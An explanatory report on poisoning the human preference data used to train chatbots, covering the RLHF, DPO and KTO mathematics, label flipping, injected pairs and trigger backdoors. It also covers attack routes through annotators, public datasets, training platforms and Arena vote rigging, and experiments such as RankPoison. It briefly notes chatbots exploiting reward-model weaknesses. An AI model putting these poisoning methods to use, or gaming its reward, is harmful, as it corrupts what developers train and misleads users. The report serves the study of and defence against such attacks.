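# Poisoning of human preference data used to train chatbots: methods, consequences and defences

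## How human preferences train a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word fragment (a token) after another. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, teaches it language and many facts, but doesn't specifically train it to answer questions well. Developers then tune the model, and for years much of that tuning has relied on records of people reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Each record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

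Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of preference pairs to change the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. The developer's own training procedure carries the corruption into the chatbot and its answers to users, so the attacker does not need to modify the chatbot directly.

### From two answers to a score

If someone asks how long to wait before seeing a doctor about a cough, a model fresh from pretraining might continue with more questions about coughs, since web pages often do. So developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For each example, training raises the probability that the model would produce that answer to that prompt. The training set need not be huge. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 24,500 examples in its experiments, made up of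 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests.

After SFT, the model's answers to the cough question vary because it draws each token at random from the likely ones, so people can compare them. For example, answer A might give three weeks as the usual limit and list the symptoms that need attention sooner, while answer B only reassures the reader that most coughs pass. An annotator reads both and picks A.

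*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in a working product, Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see the conversation so far and rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. Medical advice should be judged by other criteria, but the process is the same. The team also filters out pairs whose answers differ too much in length or in the number of emojis, since a model trained on such pairs may learn to treat longer answers as better.

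No company can pay people to judge every answer a chatbot produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

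The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If A and B score the same, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2.00 and B scores 0.61, the gap is 1.39, exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and the predicted chance is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For one pair, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

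loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With the scores above, the loss is −ln 0.80, about 0.22, if the record favours A, and −ln 0.20, about 1.61, if it favours B. The training step widens or narrows the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the reward model had given to the other outcome, which is 0.20 for the record that favours A and 0.80 for the one that favours B. In this example, a label that contradicts what the reward model has learned so far therefore has four times as much effect on the gap as a label that confirms it.

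If 80 of 100 annotators prefer A, these pulls balance at a gap of ln(80/20), which is again 1.39, and the loss is smallest there. Switching ten of those 80 votes lowers the best gap to 0.85, and switching 31 makes it negative, so the reward model scores B above A. These figures don't show how many labels an attacker would need to switch in practice, because real datasets rarely hold a hundred votes on one question and a reward model generalises across many similar pairs. They do show why defenders would struggle to identify a single switched label, since it looks just like a label from one of the 20 annotators who honestly preferred B.

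### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, often using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The chatbot generates an answer to the cough question and the reward model scores it. PPO then raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the score is higher than expected and lowers it if the score is lower, while limiting how much each update can change the chatbot. Over many prompts, the chatbot comes to give answers like A far more often than answers like B.

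High scores are not the whole objective, however. What PPO maximises, on average over prompts and answers, is

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

where π is the chatbot in training and π_SFT is the model as SFT left it. The KL term measures drift. It takes the answers that the chatbot now produces and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was at the start. The number β sets the price of that drift.

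A reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those people compared, and an optimiser with no penalty for straying will eventually reach strange answers that happen to score well. NVIDIA met a version of this problem while training its largest open model. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), chatbots exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often as they grew more capable, particularly when the reward model was smaller than the chatbot.

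β has a large effect on the tuned chatbot's behaviour. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If A and B start out equally likely and A's reward is 1.39 higher, then at β = 1 the tuned chatbot gives A four times as often as B, the same 80% as among the annotators. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 16 to one, and at β = 0.1 it is about a million to one. Actual PPO runs stop well short of the exact solution, but a weak penalty still tends to make the chatbot give the higher-reward answer nearly every time, even when its lead is modest or was created by an attacker. The penalty restrains all drift equally, so it gives some protection against a corrupted reward model but also makes the chatbot learn less from a sound one.

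Best-of-N is a simpler way to get high scores. The developer samples N answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the chatbot to imitate it. If only 20% of the model's answers to the cough question mention the warning signs, and the reward model ranks those answers highest, then with N = 8 the kept answer will mention them about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Nie and colleagues use a similar method, which they call rejection sampling. They draw the prompts from recent user traffic and rebuild the training set for each new version of the model, which then goes through SFT, further preference training and reinforcement learning.

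Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It relies on the exact solution above, read backwards: if a tuned chatbot's probabilities follow from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the probabilities. The implied reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since SFT, plus a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

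loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_SFT(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_SFT(y⁻|x)])

and the developer can now train the chatbot on the pairs directly. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The two logarithms differ by ln 4, so at β = 1 the chatbot's implied prediction is once more that 80% of people prefer A. At β = 0.1 the same change implies only 53%, and training would keep pushing. DPO is cheaper and simpler than PPO, but each pair, sound or corrupted, acts on the chatbot itself, and there is no separate reward model for the developer to examine first.

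KTO, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, learns from single answers marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat window, so it does not need pairs. It uses the same implied reward as DPO and compares it with a reference point, which is roughly the chatbot's average drift so far. Training pushes the reward for good answers above that point and the reward for bad ones below it, and pushes less once an answer is far enough on the right side.

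### Kinds of poisoning

In label flipping, the attacker swaps which answer in an existing pair is marked as preferred. The question about the cough and both answers stay the same, but B is now marked as preferred.

Injection adds new pairs to the dataset. For instance, a cough syrup seller could contribute pairs in which an answer that names its brand is marked as better than an equally good answer that does not.

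A backdoor is behaviour implanted during training that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the chatbot answers as usual, so a developer who tests it with ordinary questions finds nothing wrong.

These categories overlap because flipping and injection are things an attacker does to the data, while a backdoor is a result. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, use "label flipping" for an attack that adds a trigger phrase to some prompts and swaps the answers in those pairs only, which produces a backdoor. Researchers usually report a poison rate, the poisoned share of a dataset, alongside an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. The poison rate means little unless the reader knows which examples it is a share of. In the SFT part of Sanderson and colleagues'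 experiments, a rate of 2% refers to the 4,500 refusals, which is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the whole set of 24,500.

Poisoning can also happen earlier, during pretraining. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates attacks on preference data from attacks on pretraining text, where someone might edit encyclopaedia entries or arrange for web crawlers to pick up doctored pages. The model learns to continue pretraining text, which contains no judgements about which answers are better, so the attacker has to supply false statements for the model to absorb among trillions of tokens of other text. A preference dataset is far smaller, and its purpose is to settle which answers the chatbot should give. Results about how much poisoned data an attack needs in one setting do not carry over to the other.

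Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a fake page about cough remedies can end up in the search results and then in the reply. Planting such a page involves no training and leaves the model unchanged. Removing the page from the search results removes the false advice, whereas a poisoned model keeps its behaviour until somebody retrains or replaces it.

### Human preferences in training in 2026

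Feedback from AI is one of two substitutes that now do much of the work human comparisons used to do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as replacing the human probability in the comparison model with an AI's estimate, which costs much less but carries whatever biases the AI judge has. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the experiments in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), contains 63,967 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4 for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

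The other substitute is a reward that a computer can check. In one part of the training described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the model writes programs for competition problems, and software compiles each program and runs it against tests. A program that gets full credit receives a reward of 1, and any other program receives 0. There is no such test for whether an answer about a cough is clear, suitably cautious and free of needless alarm, and developers still turn to people mostly to judge qualities like these.

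NVIDIA's reports describe in unusual detail how training is divided between checkable rewards and human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using checkable rewards in the main stage of reinforcement learning and RLHF in a separate later stage, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. Six months later, Nemotron 3.5 Super mixed the two kinds of reward in one stage. NVIDIA then trained a specialised "alignment teacher" for conversation, primarily by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final model learned from this teacher and several others, with the alignment teacher handling 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. The alignment teacher therefore had a substantial role, although these are shares of prompts, not of human labels.

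Many reward models are now generative, which means they write out their reasoning before scoring instead of returning only a number. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) goes through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Such a model still has to learn what counts as a better answer. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model by rewarding it for matching the rankings and scores in preference data, so a corrupted label would reward it for the wrong verdict. The data included HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and votes from the public comparison site LMArena. Nemotron-Cascade 2 used the same collection for its own RLHF, so corruption in a shared dataset could in principle reach more than one model.

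Some developers have cut down on human labels much further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional reward models, which needed extensive annotation, with a generative one that works from written rubrics and needs only a minimal set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, collects no new labels. It takes its rewards from an existing open model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so it depends on the data Skywork used to train that model. These changes may not make poisoning harder. A developer can check a small set of labels by hand, unlike a set of a million, but each bad label makes up a larger share of a small set.

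Sanderson and colleagues regard GRPO, a popular algorithm, as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it compares a group of answers by a rule-based reward and uses no preference labels. But the protection comes from the rule-based reward, not the algorithm. DeepSeek also trains with GRPO, and for tasks that are hard to check it takes the rewards from its generative judge.

Products built for conversation rely most on human feedback. For Meta's AI characters, the primary reward signal was the preferences of trained annotators. Nie and colleagues also used models that predicted user behaviour, such as the chance of a thumbs-up, but only as a supplement because the raw signals were so noisy.

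The companies behind the most capable chatbots disclose much less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that users' interactions with ChatGPT may be used for training, depending on their settings, and that outside vendors and experienced professionals create training data. Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback among the possible sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and says the later training aims to make the model behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a document the company wrote. Neither account gives the number of preference labels or their weight in training.

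## Who could corrupt preference data, and by what route

Preference data usually passes through several organisations before a developer trains on it. A data company recruits annotators, often through contractors, and collects their verdicts on its own platform. The developer may then use third-party software to train a reward model on the verdicts. Some developers also take data from strangers through open datasets, public voting sites or the feedback buttons under a chatbot's answers. A dishonest participant or an intruder could alter the data at any of these points.

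How much of the data an attacker could alter depends on their role. An annotator chooses the preferred answer but seldom the question. Someone who publishes a dataset controls the question, both answers and the preference label. Whoever runs the training software can change all of these after everyone else has finished checking them.

### Paid annotators and their contractors

A malicious annotator can mark the worse answer as better, and write misleading answers where the task calls for writing. The annotator's share of the work limits the damage. If 200 people divide a project equally, each person supplies 0.5% of the labels, and probably only a few of an attacker's labels concern the product or subject they care about.

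Having several people judge each pair gives only partial protection against a malicious annotator. Suppose three annotators vote and the majority decides. If each honest annotator has an 80% chance of preferring the better answer, three honest annotators pick the worse one about 10% of the time. If one of the three always votes for the worse answer, the majority picks it 36% of the time, because only one of the other two has to vote for it as well.

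Annotation accounts are sold on a black market, though buyers may not receive what they pay for. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade on Facebook and WhatsApp in accounts at Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, whose customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Reporters posed as participants. One seller asked for $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, then for another $30, then for another $50. The reporters paid the first two amounts but never received the account. Another person offered access to an Indian account for $25, and a man with a Kenyan phone number claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day.

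Outlier catches some of this. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained to the reporters that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and investigates suspicious accounts, but it did not directly answer whether it can be sure the person who signed up is the one doing the work.

The people in these chats wanted wages, and AlgorithmWatch found nobody who had bought an account to change what a model learns. A company that wanted to do so could easily afford sums like these, and the account would keep earning money while it was used to submit bad labels. Getting enough accounts onto the right project, and keeping them there, would be harder.

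Bad work can get through on a large scale. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded a Scale AI programme for training Google's AI with gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning, according to internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained and Futurism describes. Scale had meant to staff the programme with experts. In many cases the spammers still got paid. Most of what the documents describe is written material, which a reviewer can recognise as nonsense much more easily than a wrong choice between two sensible answers.

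Clients may not know who made the choice, either. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* recounts an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified people recruited as "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. Haste also causes errors. A worker who rated answers for Google's Bard chatbot told Fortune (2023) that software flagged people for taking their time, which Google disputed. Hurried, unqualified or bored annotators produce many wrong labels without meaning to harm the model, so a saboteur among them would be hard to identify. Some researchers have proposed payment rules that make honest annotation more profitable.

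An intruder could reach more data than any single annotator could. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Scale AI kept confidential training materials in Google Docs that outsiders could open and, in some cases, edit. No outsider is known to have rewritten a project's rating instructions, but if one did, honest annotators would produce corrupted labels, and comparing their labels would not reveal the problem.

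The most serious known breach in the industry concerned confidentiality. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed in spring 2026 that it had been hacked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor linked the incident to malicious code that a group called TeamPCP had planted in LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting applications to AI services. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records.

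Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The public reports describe stolen data but don't mention altered data. The breach doesn't show that the intruders could have poisoned anything, because permission to read a database doesn't always include permission to change it. It could still help a later attacker, since stolen project files may reveal what a developer asks annotators to reward.

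### Contributors to public datasets

An attacker can poison open datasets without getting hired. Anyone who contributes to one, or publishes a new one, can write whole preference pairs, and a language model can generate thousands of them cheaply. Getting a serious developer to use the data is harder. Maintainers of a well-known dataset may reject odd contributions, and an unknown dataset may attract no users. But poisoned data that is accepted could spread widely, because developers reuse datasets, as NVIDIA has done.

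The evidence for this route comes from experiments. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, review earlier work in which researchers added preference pairs that taught reward models to favour texts with chosen keywords or a particular format, such as lists, links or emojis. They object that many of these studies assume the attacker has direct access to the entire preference dataset, which may not be true in practice.

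The objection is weaker for public data, which anyone can read in full. An attacker can study every existing pair, train their own reward model on them and test the planned additions before submitting any. Write access is harder to get, but adding pairs requires much less of it than changing existing ones. It is unknown whether anyone has slipped malicious pairs into a preference dataset that a major developer used.

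### Outside training platforms

Many companies and researchers tune models with training programs written by others. They use open-source tools such as TRL, which had passed 8 million downloads by early 2025, or hand their data to a service. Entezami and Naseh consider an attack in which the user supplies a sound preference dataset and the platform alters it during training. The user's own copy is unchanged, so checking it again would not reveal the attack.

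The imagined user wants a model that produces less hate speech. The platform contains a hidden classifier that searches the user's preference pairs for hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age. The platform flips the labels on some or all of the pairs it finds and leaves the rest unchanged. Users with other aims get normal results, which would help the platform keep a good reputation.

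Entezami and Naseh ran the classifier on 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, and it flagged a quarter of them. They then flipped different shares of the flagged pairs and trained two small reward models on each version of the data, one built on DistilBERT and one on the smallest GPT-2. The table gives the share of HH-RLHF test pairs on which each reward model agreed with the human choice; guessing would score 50%.

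| Flagged pairs flipped | Approximate number | Poison rate in the 6,192 pairs | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 387 | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 774 | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 1,161 | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 1,548 | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

A user would struggle to detect the attack from these numbers. Flipping a quarter of the flagged pairs lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points, and a user who has only the poisoned model has nothing to compare it with. The GPT-2 figures don't fall steadily, which suggests that differences of about half a point are due to chance.

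Overall accuracy also doesn't show which pairs the poisoning affected. If a quarter of the test pairs involved hate speech too, a reward model that reversed all its preferences on those pairs and kept the rest would score about 58%. DistilBERT's accuracy falls to 59%, close to that level, while GPT-2's falls less than halfway to it. This comparison is rough because the test set may contain a different share of hate speech pairs. More direct evidence comes from 1,284 separate texts relevant to hate speech, which the poisoned reward models generally scored higher than the clean ones did.

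Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to tune three sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 762 million parameters, with one pass of PPO. They scored the answers with the clean reward model. Answers from the poisoned versions tended to score lower, and flipping 25% of the flagged pairs was enough to shift the scores noticeably, but the pattern varied between models. The largest model, when trained on fully flipped data, mostly gave answers that scored near zero, which Entezami and Naseh interpreted as a loss of quality.

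This is weak evidence about chatbots people use. The models are tiny and old, and Entezami and Naseh report shifts in score distributions but not how often a model produced hate speech. A reward model judged the answers instead of people, and it agrees with human choices only about two times in three. The experiment does show that a platform can pick out one subject in somebody else's data and reverse what a reward model learns about it, with little loss in the accuracy figure a user would probably check.

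It also gives the attacker a lot of power. A platform that runs the whole training process could alter the finished model directly instead of flipping labels. Flipping labels makes more sense for an attacker with less access, such as someone who controls a few lines of code in a library that other people run. The LiteLLM case shows that criminals can get malicious code into software that developers download millions of times a day. That code collected passwords and other credentials, and defenders removed it within hours of finding it. Code that swapped some preference labels would be harder to notice.

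Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, consider an attacker whose only power is to intercept each human verdict on its way to the training algorithm and, if they choose, replace it. The attacker leaves verdicts on the desired behaviour unchanged and uses false ones to make all other behaviour look worthless. They prove that under certain assumptions the algorithm ends up close to the attacker's chosen behaviour, and they check this in simulations of an abstract learning problem, without training a chatbot. They measure the attacker's effort by the number of verdicts changed, which leaves out the work of getting into the developer's systems, and that may take the most effort in practice.

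### Public sites that compare chatbots

Anyone with a browser can vote on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to a public ranking, which it calculates with the Bradley–Terry formula. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was worth $3.1 billion by October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It sells model developers detailed analysis based on its users' feedback.

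A false vote can therefore distort Arena's ranking. It can also mislead a developer who trains on the votes, as NVIDIA has done, or who uses them to choose between the model variants that Arena lets developers test before release. The attacker controls the prompt and the vote but can't write the answers, and isn't supposed to know which model wrote which answer.

That anonymity turned out to be weak. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google, Berkeley and other institutions, trained simple classifiers to recognise 22 models by the words in their responses. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. The researchers then used past votes, rather than the live site, to simulate an attacker who always votes for, or always against, one model.

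Moving a model by one place generally took fewer than a thousand votes. In the simulation, 696 votes lifted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first, and 557 pushed the leading version of ChatGPT down to second. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes.

The site picks the two models at random, so an attacker has to submit many prompts before the target model appears. The 696 votes for Gemini required about 45,000 attempts. The researchers estimate that this would cost $440 on a site with no defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Arena has always had some defences. If it also refused repeated prompts, the researchers estimate that each attempt would cost about $2.20, which would raise the cost of promoting Gemini to roughly $99,000. A company that sells chatbots could afford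 that much more easily than a prankster could.

Such a company would also have an easier job than an outsider, because it can log everything its own model writes and check answers on the site against that log. This makes promoting its own model simpler than demoting a rival's.

An attacker can waste fewer attempts by also voting in contests that don't include its own model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack, which works because a Bradley–Terry ranking fits all the models' scores together. If model C sits just above the attacker's model, a vote against C helps the attacker even when C is facing a third model. The simulated attacker therefore identifies both models in every contest and votes in whichever way most helps its own model. When added to 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, a few hundred rigged votes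 could improve a model's ranking. In one demonstration, rigging raised Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved it by one. Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote, so their figure of a few hundred votes should be compared with the tens of thousands of attempts in the other study.

Rankings can move so easily because the leading models are often nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang et al. (2026) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes could change which model ranked first. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, this meant 2 votes out of 57,477 in one dataset. An attacker cannot delete other people's votes, so these figures show how close the contest was, and the effort needed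 for an attack has to be estimated from the simulations.

In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. But people bet money on which model will lead the ranking, and at least one person has claimed online to have rigged votes and won such bets. Arena responded that its defences filter out such votes. Nobody has independently confirmed either account.

Changing a chatbot through these votes would probably be harder than changing the ranking. A thousand votes are under 0.06% of the 1.7 million in the simulations, and a reward model has no close contest for first place that a few votes could decide. Votes for one company's model also consistently favour its writing style but no particular claim about the world, so a competitor's chatbot trained on them might mainly learn to imitate that style. An attacker who wanted to spread a particular claim would have to write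 prompts that bring it up and vote for whichever answer supports it.

### Motives

Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, write that chatbots attacked by commercial competitors or "individuals with an axe to grind" could produce fake news, hate speech or dangerous health advice. They give this as an example in their introduction and document no case of it. The suggestion is reasonable, but it is an assumption about motive, and later papers shouldn't cite it as a finding.

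A commercial attacker's simplest aim is to promote its own product through the chatbot, and researchers have tested preference data meant to do this. The attacker might instead want the chatbot to speak badly of a rival's brand. A company outside the AI business could have either aim.

A chatbot company could have a third aim, to damage a competitor's model. Corrupted labels might make the model less accurate, more offensive or more likely to refuse harmless requests. They might also make it more expensive to run. Each token takes computing power, so labels that consistently favoured the longer of two equally good answers could raise the cost of every reply. Users might like the longer answers at first, and the developer might assume that better answers required the extra cost.

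Companies value high rankings enough that they already stretch the rules to get them. Meta submitted a special version of its Llama 4 model to Arena that it had tuned to appeal to voters, and the version took second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The model Meta released lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that users had seen in the contests. Meta had labelled the version as experimental, and nothing suggests that it rigged any votes, which would have been riskier and more expensive than tuning the model.

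Competitors also share suppliers. In 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, which also held project files for Google and xAI. There is no evidence that Meta used its stake to interfere with anyone's data, and a supplier caught interfering would lose its customers. But the investment legally brought Meta closer to its rivals' training data than an outside attacker could easily get.

The clearest evidence that people want to influence chatbots comes from campaigns that put text on the web where chatbots and AI search tools will find it, though none of these campaigns touched preference data.

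*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) draws on a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell people about the US election. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Sellers have also tried to influence chatbots. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) showed in simulations that a short addition to one popular forum page could get an invented product into AI-written reports. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of forums about medical supplements said that people were already trying this on their forums.

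Other campaigners want AI to work badly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a protest movement that hopes to feed future models enough false material to make them useless. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group drew 46,000 followers within months, and that coordinated posts briefly caused an AI search summary to include the false claim that the US president had died. Reddit regards the group as satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same technique might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective.

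These campaigns show that some people want to influence chatbots' answers, but also that most of them have an easier way to do it than poisoning preference data. A supplement seller, for example, can publish a web page cheaply, without anyone's permission, and it can affect answers within days. Poisoned labels require access, take effect only when the developer next trains a model, and may be outweighed by honest labels without the attacker ever learning why the attack failed.

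Poisoning preference data makes more sense for someone who wants to harm one particular chatbot. False text on the web can mislead every system that uses it, including the attacker's own, while labels in a developer's private dataset affect only that developer's models. The attacker would probably be a rival AI company or a hostile government, which could pay for access and wait for the result.

### Whether it has happened

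As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an attacker changed a deployed chatbot by poisoning its preference data. Scale AI's spammers corrupted training material, but apparently to make easy money, not to change a model. The Mercor hackers broke into a company that supplies training data, but the reports describe theft rather than tampering. The person who claimed to have rigged Arena's votes was trying to win a bet, and no one has shown that those votes were used to train a model.

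The absence of a known case is only weak evidence of safety, because poisoning could succeed without the developer noticing or disclosing it. A developer that noticed a strange preference in its model would have many innocent explanations to check first. To trace the fault to particular annotators, it would need records of who judged what, and it would have little reason to announce what it found.

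Still, the people known to abuse these systems mostly want to be paid, and a fraudster who wants to keep an account has good reason to agree with the other annotators. A saboteur would have to spend money and risk exposure for an effect that may never appear, so it would not be surprising if few people had tried.

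## Reversing the labels on existing comparisons

Honest annotators often label comparisons wrongly, and preference training can still work with many of these errors. A much smaller number of flipped labels can do harm if they all bias the model in the same direction.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and every label has the same chance e of ending up the wrong way round. The share of labels that favour A is then

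(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If a share p of people prefer A to B and a random share e of labels are flipped, A's expected share of the recorded labels is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The first term counts people who prefer A and whose labels are correct, and the second counts people who prefer B and whose labels are flipped. If p is 80%, A's share is 74% when e is 10% and 62% when e is 30%. The formula equals ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so random errors shrink A's lead but don't reverse it unless e exceeds one half. Chance can still reverse the result when the vote is close or few people vote, but nobody can choose which results it reverses.

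The damage might hardly show in the tuned chatbot. A share of 62% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.49 instead of 1.39, but with a weak drift penalty (β = 0.1), the exact RLHF solution still produces A more than 100 times as often as B.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 concern one topic and can be treated as votes on a single question, with 800 for A and 200 for B. An attacker who flips 301 of the votes for A reverses the majority, leaving 499 for A and 501 for B, while changing only 0.3% of the dataset. If 301 labels were instead flipped at random across the dataset, about three would be on this topic, and A would still lead by roughly 798 to 202. Random errors would have to affect more than half of all the labels, over 50,000, before B could be expected to win.

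To reverse the majority preference on a topic, an attacker must flip slightly more than s(p − ½) of all the labels in the dataset, where s is the topic's share of the dataset and p is the share of the topic's labels that agree with the majority. Obscure topics therefore take fewer flips, because s is small. If a topic fills a quarter of the dataset and has an 80% majority, the attacker must flip about 7.5% of all the labels.

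A majority of 501 to 499 is close to a tie, so a chatbot trained on it would give the two answers about equally often. With a weak drift penalty, though, a few more flips make it strongly favour B. At β = 0.1, 355 flips are enough for the exact solution to give B 90% of the time. At β = 1, the chatbot copies the proportions in the data, and reaching 90% takes 700 flips.

A reward model is a neural network that learns from all 100,000 pairs what good answers have in common, whereas this count treats each topic separately. If A is clear and careful and B is neither, the other 99,000 pairs will keep raising A's score, and 301 flips may have little effect. Generalisation can also help the attacker, because flips in one group of pairs may change the scores of similar answers elsewhere.

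The count also assumes that the attacker can change the right labels. If 200 annotators shared the work equally, each would label about five of the 1,000 pairs, and about four of those would favour A, so the attack would need some 75 dishonest annotators. An attacker who can edit the stored dataset could reverse the same labels without any annotator's help.

### Making a chatbot long-winded

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of flipping selected preference labels on a language model. They wanted to make its answers longer, and so more expensive, without making the model noticeably less safe. They took LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, through SFT, reward model training and PPO. For the preference data, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs labelled for which answer was less harmful, and flipped 5% of the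 labels.

RankPoison, Wang and colleagues' method for choosing which pairs to flip, starts with those in which the shorter answer won. It excludes the pairs whose reversal would most contradict a clean reward model's scores for safety, then picks those with the largest difference in length. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also flipped 5% at random, but again only among pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Every "random" flip therefore rewarded a longer answer, which made this version a less selective targeted attack.

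| Measure | Clean data | Random choice among suitable pairs | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 57.09% | 73.10% |
| Test pairs in which the reward model scored the longer answer higher | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% |
| Test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |
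| Harmful answers | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |

RankPoison made the average answer 36% longer. The third row suggests how much its selection of which labels to flip contributed. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the share that favour the longer answer by five percentage points. When the labels were chosen at random, the rate at which the reward model favoured the longer answer rose by a similar 4.5 points, while RankPoison raised it by 8.7. This removed the clean model's tendency to favour short answers but did not make the reward model favour long ones overall. PPO training with this reward model still produced the longer answers.

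Wang and colleagues report that a separate moderation model judged 9.90% of the poisoned chatbot's answers harmful, against 7.41% for the clean one, an increase of a third. This doesn't support their claim that the attack works "without hurting the original safety alignment performance". Two other results are in their favour. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one point, and the clean reward model gave the poisoned chatbot's answers a slightly higher average score than the clean chatbot's, 2.69 against 2.54. But the average can rise even when more answers are harmful, if the acceptable answers improve enough.

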